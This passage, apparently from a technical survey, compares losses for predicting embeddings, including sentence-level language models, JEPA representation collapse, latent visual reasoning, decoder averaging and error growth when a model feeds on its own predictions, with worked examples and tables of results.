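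These studies did not test whether êₜ represents several possible continuations. The TinyStories results would look much the same if the predictor had learned to choose one likely sentence and avoid blends that the decoder can't handle. Sampling many sentences from the same vector could distinguish the two cases. If the vector represents several continuations, the samples should include both the name and the bee, roughly in their true proportions, whereas if it represents only one sentence, they should all be paraphrases of it. SONAR's decoder learned to write one meaning from each vector, so the second outcome is quite possible.

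### Task-level training without a predicted embedding

Several of the Meta researchers have since moved from diffusion to a task-level loss. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) extended the sentence vectors to more than 4,200 language varieties and built a language model called Spectrum on top of them. In Spectrum, a six-layer network processes the embeddings of a document's sentences. A frozen Llama model with 3 billion parameters receives the processed vectors through newly trained connections and generates the next sentence token by token. The loss is the cross-entropy of those tokens.

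Spectrum's decoder, Llama, reads one processed vector for every earlier sentence, so the next sentence doesn't have to fit into a single vector. Llama is also a full language model trained to continue text, whereas SONAR's decoder was trained only to translate and reconstruct single sentences. Either difference could help with ambiguity. But Spectrum is designed to answer questions in English about documents in other languages, so its results can't show which loss predicts the next sentence best.

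Before connecting the six-layer network to Llama, Janeiro and colleagues trained it alone to predict the next sentence's embedding, once with squared error and once with a contrastive loss, which rewards a prediction for being closer to the true next sentence than to other sentences. The contrastive version did better on later tasks. This agrees with Meta's earlier results, in which the squared-error model's predictions were closest to the true sentence but had the lowest contrastive accuracy.

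### Next-concept prediction

A different line of work keeps squared error but no longer relies on it to produce text. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, trained a model called ConceptLM that predicts tokens as usual and also predicts a vector for each group of four tokens, which they call a concept. The target is the average of the network's internal vectors for those four tokens. The network doesn't output the prediction freely. It gives a weight wₙ to each entry eₙ of a small codebook and predicts the weighted sum

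ĉ = Σₙ wₙ eₙ.

Each vector is split into segments, and each segment has 64 codebook entries, so a few small codebooks allow a huge number of combinations. The model adds ĉ to its internal vectors for the tokens and predicts the next token from the sum. Its total loss is the sum of the token loss, the squared error of ĉ, and a loss that keeps the codebook entries close to the real concept vectors.

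The codebook does not prevent averaging, because expected squared error is still lowest at the midpoint of two equally likely entries. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), which describes a larger model of the same kind, gives a more limited reason for the codebook: free regression can return arbitrary vectors and doesn't define which are valid concepts. In that model the weights are probabilities, so predictions stay within the range of the entries, but so does the average of two valid concepts. Averaging does less harm here than in Meta's squared-error model because ĉ is only a hint. The layers that choose the next token also read the exact tokens so far, and the token loss trains them to use or ignore a blurred hint.

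The concept loss by itself has a small effect. A 160-million-parameter ConceptLM averaged 39.6% on nine language tasks when trained with the token loss alone. Adding the squared error without the codebook loss gave 39.5%, and using all three losses gave 40.3%. On web text, perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token) was 12.64 both with the token loss alone and with all three losses.

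The NCP-ArchPreview experiment was far larger, with 8.9 billion parameters and 5.73 trillion training tokens. The model matched the final first-stage training loss of OLMo-3-7B, an open token-level model, after 51.3% of the tokens. Its average benchmark score was 2.45 points higher after the first stage of training and 0.59 higher after the second, but it also has about a quarter more parameters. In a shorter test on 200 billion tokens, the concept model had about the same loss as an ordinary model of the same size with 85% of the computation, because its concept layers process a sequence only a quarter as long. Adding the squared-error loss to the concept layers lowered the training loss further, so predicting an average can be useful when another loss trains the model to produce the text.

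*Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) also uses the prediction of internal vectors only as an extra training signal and generates text one token at a time. This avoids the weakness of the Large Concept Model, whose decoder receives only an averaged vector, but it gives up the main saving in computation because the model has to process every token.

### Easier training and credit for paraphrases

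SONAR-LLM may have beaten squared error partly because its loss is easier to train with, and not only because that loss has a better optimum. *Discrete Stochastic Localization for Non-autoregressive Generation* (2026) considers text generators that recover token embeddings from noise. In that setting, unlike with sentence vectors, cross-entropy on tokens and squared error on embeddings have the same best solution. The paper argues that cross-entropy is still the better training loss, because squared error allows shortcuts such as predicting the mean when several tokens are possible. Comparing the losses on sentences with only one plausible continuation would help separate the two effects.

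Squared error on SONAR vectors penalises paraphrases only lightly, an advantage that SONAR-LLM's token loss lacks. If the true sentence is "Her name was Daisy" and the model predicts "She was called Daisy", the two embeddings are close and the squared error is small, but the token loss penalises every word that differs. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) addresses this in ordinary language models by extending the loss of Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, which pools the probability of suitable synonyms. It uses a fixed list of 9,061 concepts for every model, rather than taking the synonyms from each model's own predictions. Each concept is a set of words that can replace one another in context.

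Zheng and Shani trained nine existing models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in this way. The trained models beat the baselines in 26 of 27 comparisons on knowledge and sentiment tasks and were about level with them on common-sense tasks. The method works on single words, so it doesn't cover paraphrases like "She was called Daisy", which change the structure of the whole sentence. A sentence-level version would need to group sentences by meaning and train on the decoder's total probability for the group, so that the loss penalizes a different name but not a paraphrase of the right sentence.

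## Predicting learned representations without a decoder

Almost every system in the last section ultimately produces words, so a token loss can determine which details of a predicted vector matter. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a vector that the system itself computes, and no decoder or task outcome scores the prediction. Engineers usually discard the predictor after training and keep the encoder, whose vectors feed a classifier or planner. A blurred prediction therefore does no direct harm, but the encoder may learn very little from training on blurred predictions.

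### How a JEPA trains

Dinh and Vo describe the standard design for images, I-JEPA:

1. A context encoder with weights θ reads the visible patches of an image.
2. A target encoder of the same architecture, with weights ξ, reads the whole image and returns a vector yⱼ for each patch j.
3. A predictor receives the context encoder's output and the position of a hidden patch, and returns a guess ŷⱼ.
4. The loss is ‖ŷⱼ − yⱼ‖², averaged over the hidden patches.

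The gradient changes only the context encoder and the predictor. The target encoder follows at a distance, through a moving average of the context encoder's weights:

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ.

With τ = 0.996, the value that Dinh and Vo used, the contribution of earlier weights to ξ halves about every 173 steps. If the gradient also reached the target encoder, training could lower the loss directly by making the targets easier to predict.

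### What an encoder gains by forgetting

The conditional variance of a pixel target depends only on the data, but that of an embedding target also depends on the encoder. Suppose a red ball could appear on either side of the screen, and the target encoder records that the ball is in the frame but not which side it is on. Both futures then have the same embedding, so the conditional variance is zero and the average equals the target exactly. The main appeal of predicting embeddings is that an encoder can discard details such as the texture of the screen or the ripples on a pond, which leaves less for squared error to blur.

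Hiding part of the input also helps, even without a learned target. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analysed a small linear network trained on data in which all the input numbers share a weak signal and each also has its own independent noise. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, r the direction that the network encodes and ρ the fraction of numbers it cannot see. Encoding r lowers the squared error in proportion to

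rᵀΣr when the network reconstructs numbers it can see, and

ρ(1 − ρ) · rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r when it predicts hidden ones.

The diagonal of Σ holds each number's variance. The reconstructing network therefore tends to represent a very noisy input, but representing that input doesn't help the predicting network, because no other number helps to predict it. With enough data, the predicting network provably finds the shared signal in cases where the reconstructing network misses it, no matter how many examples per input number the reconstructing network gets.

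A JEPA can lower its loss by discarding information, whether or not that information is useful. If the target encoder multiplies all its vectors by s, the lowest possible squared error changes from V to s²V, so setting s = 0.1 removes 99% of the loss without teaching the network anything. Some JEPAs prevent this by rescaling every vector to length 1, but the encoder can still collapse by giving every input the same direction, which makes the loss exactly zero.

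Collapse can also be partial. In Dinh and Vo's example, an encoder could give the same vector to a sentence about a cat on a mat and a sentence about a dog on a rug. If the encoder sorts all inputs into K groups and returns one vector per group, a predictor can reach zero loss while the vectors vary in at most K − 1 directions. They present this as a problem for text, but the construction works equally well for images.

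They argue that images resist collapse because a context encoder with a constant output would give the predictor no information beyond a patch's position. The predictor could then do no better than output the average target at that position, which gives a high loss as long as the targets differ between images. But the target encoder is a delayed copy of the context encoder, so if the context encoder collapses and stays collapsed, the targets stop differing too, and the loss no longer penalizes the collapse. The slow updates make this less likely but don't rule it out.

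### Images against sentences

In July 2026, Dinh and Vo compared an image JEPA with a text version they call T-JEPA. The image model trained on 100,000 photographs and the text model on 100,000 English sentences, each with up to five gaps of up to five tokens. Dinh and Vo held out 10% of the data and trained on the rest for 15 passes.

They estimated how much the context vector reveals about the target, using a contrastive test against a queue of 2,048 other vectors, on which a perfect score would be about 7.6 nats. For the conditional variance of text, they took 16 completions of each gap from a frozen masked language model and ran them through the target encoder. For images they used altered versions of the hidden region. They also computed the effective rank,

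exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the vectors' variance along the i-th principal direction. It is 1 when all the vectors lie on a line, and it can be as large as the vector is long.

| On held-out data | Image model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | rises steadily | never above 0.35 nats |
| Conditional variance at step 9,340 | 0.0059 | 0.0116 |
| Effective rank before step 9,340 | growing towards 4.7–4.85 | about 4.66 |
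| Effective rank at the end | 4.7–4.85 | 1.57 |
| Length of the vectors | 1,280 | 1,024 |

The text model's held-out loss rose sharply at step 9,340, and its effective rank spiked and then fell to 1.57. Its information score had levelled off thousands of steps earlier, so Dinh and Vo conclude that unpredictable targets came first and caused the collapse. The order of events was the same in five independent runs, each on a different sample of sentences.

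Several details weaken the causal claim. The image model used fewer than five effective directions out of 1,280, so before step 9,340 the two models were about equally close to collapse. Their conditional variances were about the same from soon after the start until roughly step 7,000. The altered images probably lead to an underestimate of how ambiguous a hidden patch is, because they are variants of one picture rather than different contents. Training lasted at least 21,000 steps and the learning rate rose for the first two-thirds of it, so the rate was still rising when the text model failed. Dinh and Vo report that shorter warm-ups and fixed rates made the model collapse sooner. The learning rate may have set off the instability, and ambiguity may have made the model more vulnerable to it.

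The text model's conditional variance later fell to 0.0012, below the image model's 0.0017, because all its vectors had moved closer together. A low conditional variance is a good sign only when the total variance stays high, so R² is the better measure.

To test practical tasks, Dinh and Vo trained new models on 3 million sentences and froze them. A classifier using T-JEPA's vectors labeled film reviews as positive or negative with 50.0% accuracy, the same as giving every review one label. With vectors from BERT, which learns to predict the hidden words themselves, the accuracy was 81.9%. On a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, T-JEPA scored 33.3% and BERT 59.7%.

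The BYOL baseline gives better evidence about ambiguity than T-JEPA does. Like T-JEPA, BYOL trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself, but it compares two versions of a whole sentence. Accuracy on the reviews was 50.2% when both versions had gaps, and 61.8% when one version was intact and the other had 15–20% of its words replaced. Replacing words leaves fewer gaps to guess at, so the result fits the ambiguity explanation, although an intact sentence also contains more information.

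### Where regression to embeddings worked

Predicting learned representations can also work for text. In 2022 Baevski and colleagues at Meta introduced data2vec, which trained separate models for speech, images and text with the same method. For text, a student network read a sentence with some tokens masked and was trained by regression to match the internal vectors that a slowly updated teacher network computed from the full sentence. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the text model did about as well as a comparable model trained to predict the masked tokens.

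The teacher's vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, most of which the student can also see. Two words that fit the same gap therefore have more similar targets than they would in a dictionary of word vectors. This can't fully explain the difference in results, because T-JEPA's target encoder also reads the full sentence. data2vec also mostly hid scattered single tokens rather than runs of up to five, and it trained on far more text. Its developers kept training the network on each task before testing it, while Dinh and Vo froze theirs. The comparison shows that regression to embeddings can work for text, but it doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

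For video, V-JEPA 2 (Assran and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest example. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video to predict the embeddings of hidden regions, and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the result of a given arm movement. Robot arms in two laboratories then used it to plan how to pick up and place objects. Its loss is the absolute error, not the squared error, but the targets still need to be concentrated. In most videos, the surrounding picture and the other frames determine much of a hidden region. The robot model also receives the arm's movement as an input, which is the main cause of what happens next.

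A target can also be too easy to predict. In *PhiJEPA*, Yamada and Tsai (2026) trained image models that saw a quarter of each image's patches and predicted half of the image's patches, mostly in one large block. A classifier using the encoder's vectors reached 72.1% accuracy on ImageNet. When they scattered the same number of targets across the image, accuracy fell to 50.2%, probably because the predictor could fill in most of them from their neighbours. Predicting every hidden patch gave 69.5%.

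Squared error on embeddings can beat a token loss when the input fully determines the target. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes an autoencoder that compresses text into vectors, which a diffusion model uses to generate new text. Training the autoencoder to rebuild a language model's hidden vectors with squared error led to much better generated text than training it to rebuild the tokens with cross-entropy. Combining the two losses was worse than using squared error alone. The autoencoder's input is the sentence it must rebuild, so there are no alternatives to average. The diffusion model handles the ambiguity later, when it generates new text.

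### Predictors that return a distribution

If the target embedding has several likely values, the predictor can output a distribution over them. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* proposes modelling the context vector z and the target vector y together, first with one normal distribution and then with a mixture of several. The loss splits into two parts:

−log p(z, y) = −log p(y|z) − log p(z).

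The first part of the loss trains the prediction, and a mixture lets the prediction put separate peaks on different answers. The second part scores the context vectors, which is supposed to stop them from collapsing.

When the target is learned, the encoder and the model can lower a likelihood loss just by shrinking the scale of the vectors, which cannot happen when the targets are words. If the encoder halves all its vectors and the model scales its predicted distribution to match, the density doubles along every dimension. The loss then falls by log 2 ≈ 0.69 per dimension, although the predictions are no better.

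The paper identifies a related failure and calls it the Mahalanobis trace trap. A normal distribution's negative log-likelihood contains ½uᵀS⁻¹u, where u is the joint vector of context and target and S its covariance. If S comes from the same batch of n-dimensional vectors, centred on their mean, the batch average of uᵀS⁻¹u is

trace(S⁻¹S) = n,

whatever the vectors are. The term that should pull each context towards its target becomes a constant. What remains is ½ log det S, which is lowest when the vectors shrink. The paper's remedies include learned mixture centres shared by the whole dataset and a separate network that predicts a mixture for each context. It reports that the mixtures recovered several answers per input on synthetic data and learned useful features from small photographs. Those experiments do not include text, where the averaging is worst.

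### Denoising the predicted embedding

PhiJEPA keeps a single predicted vector and adds a second predictor. Yamada and Tsai randomly change the colours, blur and noise of each image. The context encoder sees patches of one altered version, and the first predictor guesses the target encoder's vectors for a differently altered version. The second predictor, a small network, then maps each guess to the vector for the clean image. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier on the frozen vectors labelled the regions of photographs, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions.

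| Context | Target of the first predictor | Second predictor | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | No | 66.2% |
| Altered | Clean | No | 65.4% |
| Altered | Altered differently | No | 65.9% |
| Altered | Altered in the same way | Yes | 67.8% |
| Altered | Altered differently | Yes | 69.2% |

Altering the images doesn't help without the second predictor. Using both improves on the plain version by 3 points, though each row is a single training run.

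The method uses averaging to discard irrelevant detail. The context doesn't reveal how the other version was altered, so by design the same context has many possible first targets. Under Yamada and Tsai's loss, the best prediction points in the average direction of those targets, which keeps the content and loses the random blur and colour. The method therefore suits ambiguity about details that don't matter, but it doesn't help when a ball may be on either side. Yamada and Tsai warn that the predictor can produce plausible but wrong content when the visible part doesn't determine the hidden part.

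They also kept the predictor after training and used it to fill in hidden patches for a planner that pushes a T-shaped block. With the block covered and the picture blurred, the planner succeeded 33% of the time without a predictor, 65% with this one, and 25% with the plain version's predictor. When the picture was covered but sharp, the plain version did slightly better, 63% to 59%.

### Embedding losses beside a token loss

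A language model can also keep its token loss and predict embeddings as an extra task, as ConceptLM does. The token loss works against collapse, because a model that gives every text the same vector can't predict words. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that reads a language model's last hidden vector and predicts a vector from one of its middle layers several tokens later. It trains this network with a loss of 1 minus the cosine similarity, then discards it after training. Upcoming tokens are ambiguous, so these predictions are averages too, but the model never uses them to generate text.

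They trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The ordinary model solved 46.4% of the held-out puzzles. With the extra loss, it solved 50.6% when the target vector was one token ahead, 55.5% at four tokens and 56.7% at eight. General language modelling barely changed, with a perplexity per byte of 1.684 against 1.683. A model with extra heads that predict the later tokens themselves solved 58.9% of the puzzles, but its perplexity was worse, at 1.698, and it needed about 60 times as many extra parameters.

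Czinczoll and colleagues also tried to prevent collapse with a penalty that keeps the vectors at different positions from becoming similar. The hidden vectors then contained more information about later tokens, but perplexity rose to 1.694, so the penalty did more harm than good in a model already trained with a token loss.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to write routes through street networks, using cross-entropy to predict up to four steps ahead. Predicting several steps ahead made the models slightly more likely to jump between unconnected streets that lead to the same place. To counter this, they added two squared errors. One pulls each long-range prediction towards the hidden vector that the model computes from the true route, and the other pulls it towards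 the embedding of the true token.

On a city-like network, the average probability of such an illegal jump was 0.000022 for a model that predicts one step, 0.000133 for one that predicts four, and 0.000082 for one that predicts four with the added embedding losses. The embedding losses cut the four-step model's probability by about 40%, but it was still almost four times the one-step model's. On real taxi routes in Manhattan, where the models predicted up to eight steps ahead, 73.3% of routes survived forced detours with the embedding losses and 71.6% without them, a gap about as large as the standard error. The main comparisons always use both squared errors together, so they don't show which one helps.

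### Reasoning steps matched to image features

Some models that answer questions about pictures now reason partly in hidden vectors, often called latent tokens. Between ordinary words, the model produces a few of these vectors to represent an intermediate picture, such as an enlarged detail or a sketch. During training, a squared-error or cosine loss pulls the vectors towards an image encoder's features of the real intermediate picture, and cross-entropy trains the words. If the question and the photograph determine which detail to enlarge, the target varies little and regression is a reasonable choice. If several sketches would help equally, the model learns to predict an average of their features.

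Tong, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Sketch-in-Latents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. It scored 84.3% on V\*, a test of finding small details in cluttered photographs. The model they started from scored 78.5%, and a version trained on the same data without the hidden steps scored 69.1%. Since training on the text alone made the model worse, the comparison with that version overstates the method's benefit. They varied the weight of the squared error from 0.1 to 1.0 but never set it to zero, so the experiment can't separate the effect of matching image features from that of having hidden steps at all.

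Adhikari and Lapata (2026), in *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings*, doubt that such models imagine pictures. They examined LVR, a similar method trained by matching image features, and found that it was as accurate with one or two hidden vectors as with many, although most training pictures had more than eight. Their alternative is trained to predict a single embedding of the whole worked solution, alongside the usual token loss, and produces no hidden steps when it answers. It scored 81.5% on V\* and LVR scored 80.1%, a difference of about three of the 191 questions. The result mainly shows that a model can do without the hidden steps.

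Other researchers tested whether the answers depend on the hidden vectors. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four recent methods and found that the models largely ignored their hidden vectors, because even the true image features did little to help predict the answer in the usual training data. When the researchers built a dataset in which the features were needed, the model did use its hidden vectors, but these were nearly the same for different inputs and unlike their targets. A model that averaged over many possible pictures would produce such vectors, but so would one that had learned little. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) tested how well a model called Monet could answer questions about image regions from only its own hidden vectors. It did worse than models that guessed from the question text.

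A model can instead drop the image features and train its hidden vectors on the likelihood of the words that follow, which is a task-level loss. Mirage, the model in *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025), does this in its second stage of training. The first stage trains the hidden vectors to match compressed image embeddings with a cosine loss. The second removes that loss, because it can take capacity away from answering the question, and lets the text gradient flow back into the hidden vectors.

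*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) shows that the likelihood alone is not enough to make a model use its hidden vectors. A baseline with 16 hidden vectors, trained only on the ordinary answer loss, scored 79.51% both with the vectors and after the researchers removed them, so it had learned to ignore them. The researchers then trained a version with a stage in which the answer could depend on the image only through the hidden vectors. Under the same restriction at test time, this version scored 70.49% and the baseline scored 43.44%, no better than guessing. Training used no image-feature loss, so the restriction made the vectors useful.

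Hidden steps can collapse in text-only reasoning too. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) found that in Coconut, an early method of this kind, the vectors for different questions were almost identical after two steps. In tests of its own method on an 8-billion-parameter model, badly trained hidden vectors were worse than none. Removing the hidden steps lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while keeping them but skipping the stage that mixes them with information from the text lowered it by 23.5 points.

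The evidence for matching image features is strongest when the regression is combined with another loss. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tested extra losses on a model's internal image vectors. On a large set of questions about photographs, the model scored 77.3% without them, 77.1% with the reconstruction loss alone, and 78.1% with reconstruction, relational and contrastive losses together. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) reports that matching image features improved on the original model in three tests, and that adding a contrastive loss gained another 4.2 points on V\*. One likely reason is that, when targets are ambiguous, squared error favours a vector equally close to many of them, which a contrastive loss penalises.

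## How a task-level loss fails, and how the failure shows

Engineers often need to feed a predicted vector to another network, use it for a new task, or give it back to the model as its next input. All of these uses can fail while the task-level loss stays low. The loss can also stay high for a reason that training the predictor won't fix.

### The decoder averages the alternatives

A decoder that learned to turn each vector into one sentence may have no vector that stands for "one of these two sentences". A compromise vector then has the lowest loss, as it did for the ball with four possible positions, where the best vector was the average and gave half the probability to places the ball never reached. The averaging now appears in the words instead of the vector, so if the story about the daisy continues with either "Her name was Daisy" or "A bee landed on her", the decoder might write "Her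 bee was named Daisy".

The failure shows up as garbled blends like this one and as a loss on ambiguous inputs that is far higher than their ambiguity explains. To check whether the decoder is responsible, an engineer can take an input with known alternatives, leave out the predictor, and run gradient descent on the vector itself to lower the average loss over those alternatives. With two equally likely outcomes, the lowest possible loss is log 2 = 0.69. In the four-position example the search stops at 1.39, so no predictor could do better with that decoder. If the search gets close to 0.69 and the trained predictor doesn't, the predictor needs more work. The search can get stuck in a deep decoder, so it should be repeated from several starting vectors.

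One remedy is to let the predictor return several vectors vₖ with weights πₖ, and to train it on

−log Σₖ πₖ q(t|vₖ).

In the four-position example, the vectors (−5, 0) and (5, 0) with weights of ½ have a loss of 0.71, because each vector stands for one side and the decoder never has to represent the mixture. This approach requires choosing the number of vectors in advance, as mixtures and multi-head networks do. The alternative is to train the decoder on ambiguous cases as well. In Dragunov and colleagues' work, an adjustable decoder lowered the loss without improving the summaries, which is a reason to check the text as well as the loss.

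### The vector suits only its own decoder

Task-level training can leave the vector in a region that contains no real embeddings, such as (0, −3) in the ball example. Its own decoder still decodes it correctly, but a second network that learned from real embeddings was not trained on inputs like it.

Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, use a network that estimates how many steps an agent needs to get from one embedding to another. They note that if such a network is trained only on real embeddings, it can estimate a distance of several steps when a predicted embedding is only slightly off. To prevent this, they shift embeddings by a little random noise during training and require the estimated distance between the original and the shifted copy to stay below a limit δ in both directions. Because the estimates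 obey the triangle inequality, the shift then changes the estimated distance to any goal by at most δ.

Du and Ma's linear maps could replace a text generator's full decoder on 97% of words. Without refitting, the maps agreed with the full decoder on 96.0% of words for vectors from a second generator of the same family, and on 92.6% for vectors from a version distilled to run in 8 steps. Du and Ma advise testing any such replacement on the vectors it will receive, since clean reconstruction from true embeddings is weak evidence of how well it will handle generated ones.

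The direct test is to compare the second network's scores on predicted vectors with its scores on the true embeddings of the same examples. A warning sign that is quicker to check is a prediction that lies farther from the nearest real embedding than real neighbours usually lie from each other.

Adding a small squared-error term to the task-level loss pulls the vector back toward the targets. For the ball with three positions, a weight of 0.05 on the squared error moves the best vector from far below the targets to about (0, −1.25). Compared with (0, −3), this vector has a higher loss on the position (0.83 instead of 0.72) but a lower squared error (2.6 instead of 10). If the weight is too large, the prediction returns to the average. The engineer can also leave the predictor alone and train the second network on predicted vectors, or decode the prediction and encode the result again. If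 the second network belongs to a different model, it also needs a map between the two sets of coordinates. Pandolfo and colleagues judge such maps by squared error and by the second model's accuracy on its task when it uses the mapped vectors.

### Detail that the training task ignored

A predictor trained to identify the ball's colour may return the same vector whether the ball went left or right. If it does, no decoder, however deep, can recover the direction from that vector.

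Designers of planning systems sometimes accept this loss of detail on purpose. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a learned model of its environment, but it trains that model only to predict rewards, values and the choice of moves. DeepMind (2020) explains that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops. Grimm and colleagues formalize this idea as value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a chosen set of policies and value functions if it gives the same planning updates for them as the real environment. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small model can meet this condition even if it would be poor at generating what the agent sees.

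The guarantee covers only the chosen policies and value functions. Suppose one corridor leads to a coin and another to a gem, each worth 0.5. A model trained on value may represent both corridors with the same vector. If the gem's value doubles, the true values are 0.5 and 1, and the best single prediction from the shared vector is 0.75, which is wrong for both.

Keeping more detail does not always improve performance on the original task. *VPFlow* (2026) trained one planner's internal vectors to predict value and another's to match the encoder's next vector. Predicting the next vector more accurately went with worse planning. In one task with a robot arm and a cube, the next-vector error fell almost to zero because the encoder collapsed, and the agent never reached its goal. Predicting value prevented the collapse without an extra penalty term.

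Average scores can hide lost detail because errors are not spread evenly. In Du and Ma's experiment, the linear maps' errors were concentrated among numbers and rare words. Du and Ma then corrected half of the errors in each text, choosing them in different ways, and used another language model to score how probable the corrected texts were. Correcting rare words first improved the score by 0.0096 nats per token compared with correcting errors at random. Correcting the words about which the decoder was least certain made the score 0.0181 nats per token worse than random.

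To test for lost detail, an engineer can freeze the vectors and train a small classifier on them for the next task the system is likely to need, then train the same classifier on the original input or its full embedding. If the second classifier does much better, the detail is gone from the vectors or hard to extract. This test is worth running before any retraining, because networks often keep distinctions that their loss doesn't reward, as Yang and colleagues found with merged image labels. If the detail is missing, the engineer can add the new task to the loss or train on a finer outcome, such as a whole sentence instead of a label.

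### The previous words do the vector's work

During training, a decoder that writes a sentence one word at a time receives the true earlier words. In the daisy story, the first word, "Her" or "A", shows which sentence follows. A vector with no information about which sentence comes next therefore adds at most 0.69 nats to the loss, all at the first word, or 0.17 per word averaged over the four words of "Her name was Daisy". Even if the story so far makes the name certain, the loss penalizes a predictor only slightly for missing this.

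The decoder's other inputs matter more. SONAR's decoder receives only the vector and the current sentence, so everything from earlier sentences has to pass through the vector. The decoder in the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* also receives all the earlier tokens. Its predicted concept vector is computed from those tokens, so it adds no information that a perfect decoder couldn't get from them directly. The vector can help only by doing some of the decoder's computation in advance, and training could leave it carrying no information.

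Text autoencoders have a failure of this kind, called posterior collapse. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns a sentence into a distribution over vectors, a decoder rebuilds the sentence from a sample, and a penalty grows with the amount of information in the vector. In 2015 Bowman and colleagues reported that, with a decoder that read the true previous words, most training runs drove this penalty to zero. The vector then had the same distribution for every sentence, so the decoder worked as an ordinary language model. To prevent this, they phased in the penalty and replaced some of the previous words with a blank token, so that the decoder needed the vector.

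A task-level loss has no penalty on information, so total collapse is less likely. The evidence on partial collapse is mixed. The image-question model in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning*, trained on the answer loss alone, scored the same after the researchers removed its hidden vectors. The developers of NCP-ArchPreview, however, froze its token-level network and updated only the 17 million parameters of the codebooks and concept predictors on programming data. The average score on programming tasks rose from 30.04 to 32.69, so the decoder was clearly using the concept vectors. That model also had a separate loss on the concepts, which may be why they stayed informative.

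A simple test for this failure is to give the decoder another example's vector and recompute the loss word by word. If the loss hardly rises, the decoder gets little from the vector. If it rises only at the first word, the decoder is predicting the rest from the previous words. When the model generates text, the decoder reads its own previous words instead of the correct ones, so the failure appears as fluent text that drifts away from the input. The easiest remedy is to hide some of the previous words during training. A frozen decoder that learned to rebuild sentences from their vectors alone also protects against the failure, which is an argument for freezing SONAR's decoder.

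### Errors that grow when the model reads its own predictions

Some models use each predicted vector as the next input for many steps, without returning to real data. A loss on single steps doesn't show how these models will behave over the whole sequence.

Hong gives an extreme example for language models. The hidden vector has two parts. One part, T, determines the next-word probabilities exactly and evolves without randomness. The decoder ignores the other part, s, which changes at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance ρ. The best prediction of the next s is the current one. Every next-word prediction is perfect, yet after H steps the random changes have added up to an error of

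H · ρ.

In this construction the drift doesn't affect the text, because T never depends on s. It matters if another network takes s as input, or if s affects T later. The second could easily happen, since information that is irrelevant to the next word, such as whether a character has left the room, may determine a word several sentences later. A good next-word loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate when it runs for several steps on its own hidden vectors.

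Growth of this kind also occurs when the decoder ignores nothing. Let the state be a single number that follows

zₜ₊₁ = 0.9 zₜ + ε,

where ε is fresh noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The best one-step prediction is 0.9zₜ, with an expected squared error of 1. Feeding the prediction back H times gives 0.9ᴴzₜ. The true value differs from it by all the noise that has entered since, and noise that entered j steps before the end has shrunk by a factor of 0.9ʲ. The expected squared error is therefore

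1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … + 0.9²⁽ᴴ⁻¹⁾ = (1 − 0.9²ᴴ)/(1 − 0.9²).

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) checked this in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* by training a predictor on 4,096 simulated sequences. The predictor learned a coefficient of 0.9001.

| Steps ahead | Formula, coefficient 0.9 | Measured | Formula, coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.813 | 2 |
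| 4 | 3.00 | 3.007 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.29 | 4.298 | 8 |
| 16 | 5.08 | 5.100 | 16 |

With a coefficient of 0.9, the error levels off at 5.26, the variance of z. If the coefficient is 1, old noise never fades, so the error grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in Hong's example. No predictor could do better than the formula, and training over eight steps instead of one gave the same result, 5.101 at 16 steps. By then the prediction has shrunk to 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of the starting value, so it is close to the overall average. It explains 3% of the variance, down from 81% one step ahead.

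This error growth appears only in a free run, where the model takes its own output as input. The usual training curve is computed under teacher forcing, where the model receives the true state before each prediction, so its error stays at 0.998 however long the sequence is.

For this linear process, the repeated prediction is at least the correct mean for each horizon. That fails when the one-step mean is a curved function of the state. In Wang and colleagues' example, the next state is zₜ² + ε, so the best one-step prediction is f(z) = z². Starting from 0, the model predicts 0 for both of the next two steps. The true state is ε after one step and ε² plus new noise after two, which averages 1. This difference is a Jensen gap, the same error as computing wind power from the mean wind speed. A one-step loss can't detect it because the one-step prediction is correct.

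A third cause is a missing input. Wang and colleagues predicted the motion of a point around a circle using only its horizontal position, and a single such position doesn't show which way the point is heading. Eight steps ahead, the error was 2.268 with the current position alone and 0.030 with the last eight positions. A test at a single horizon can mislead. At 16 steps, the error with the current position alone fell to 0.778, but only because the point completes a circle in about 15.7 steps and was nearly back where it started.

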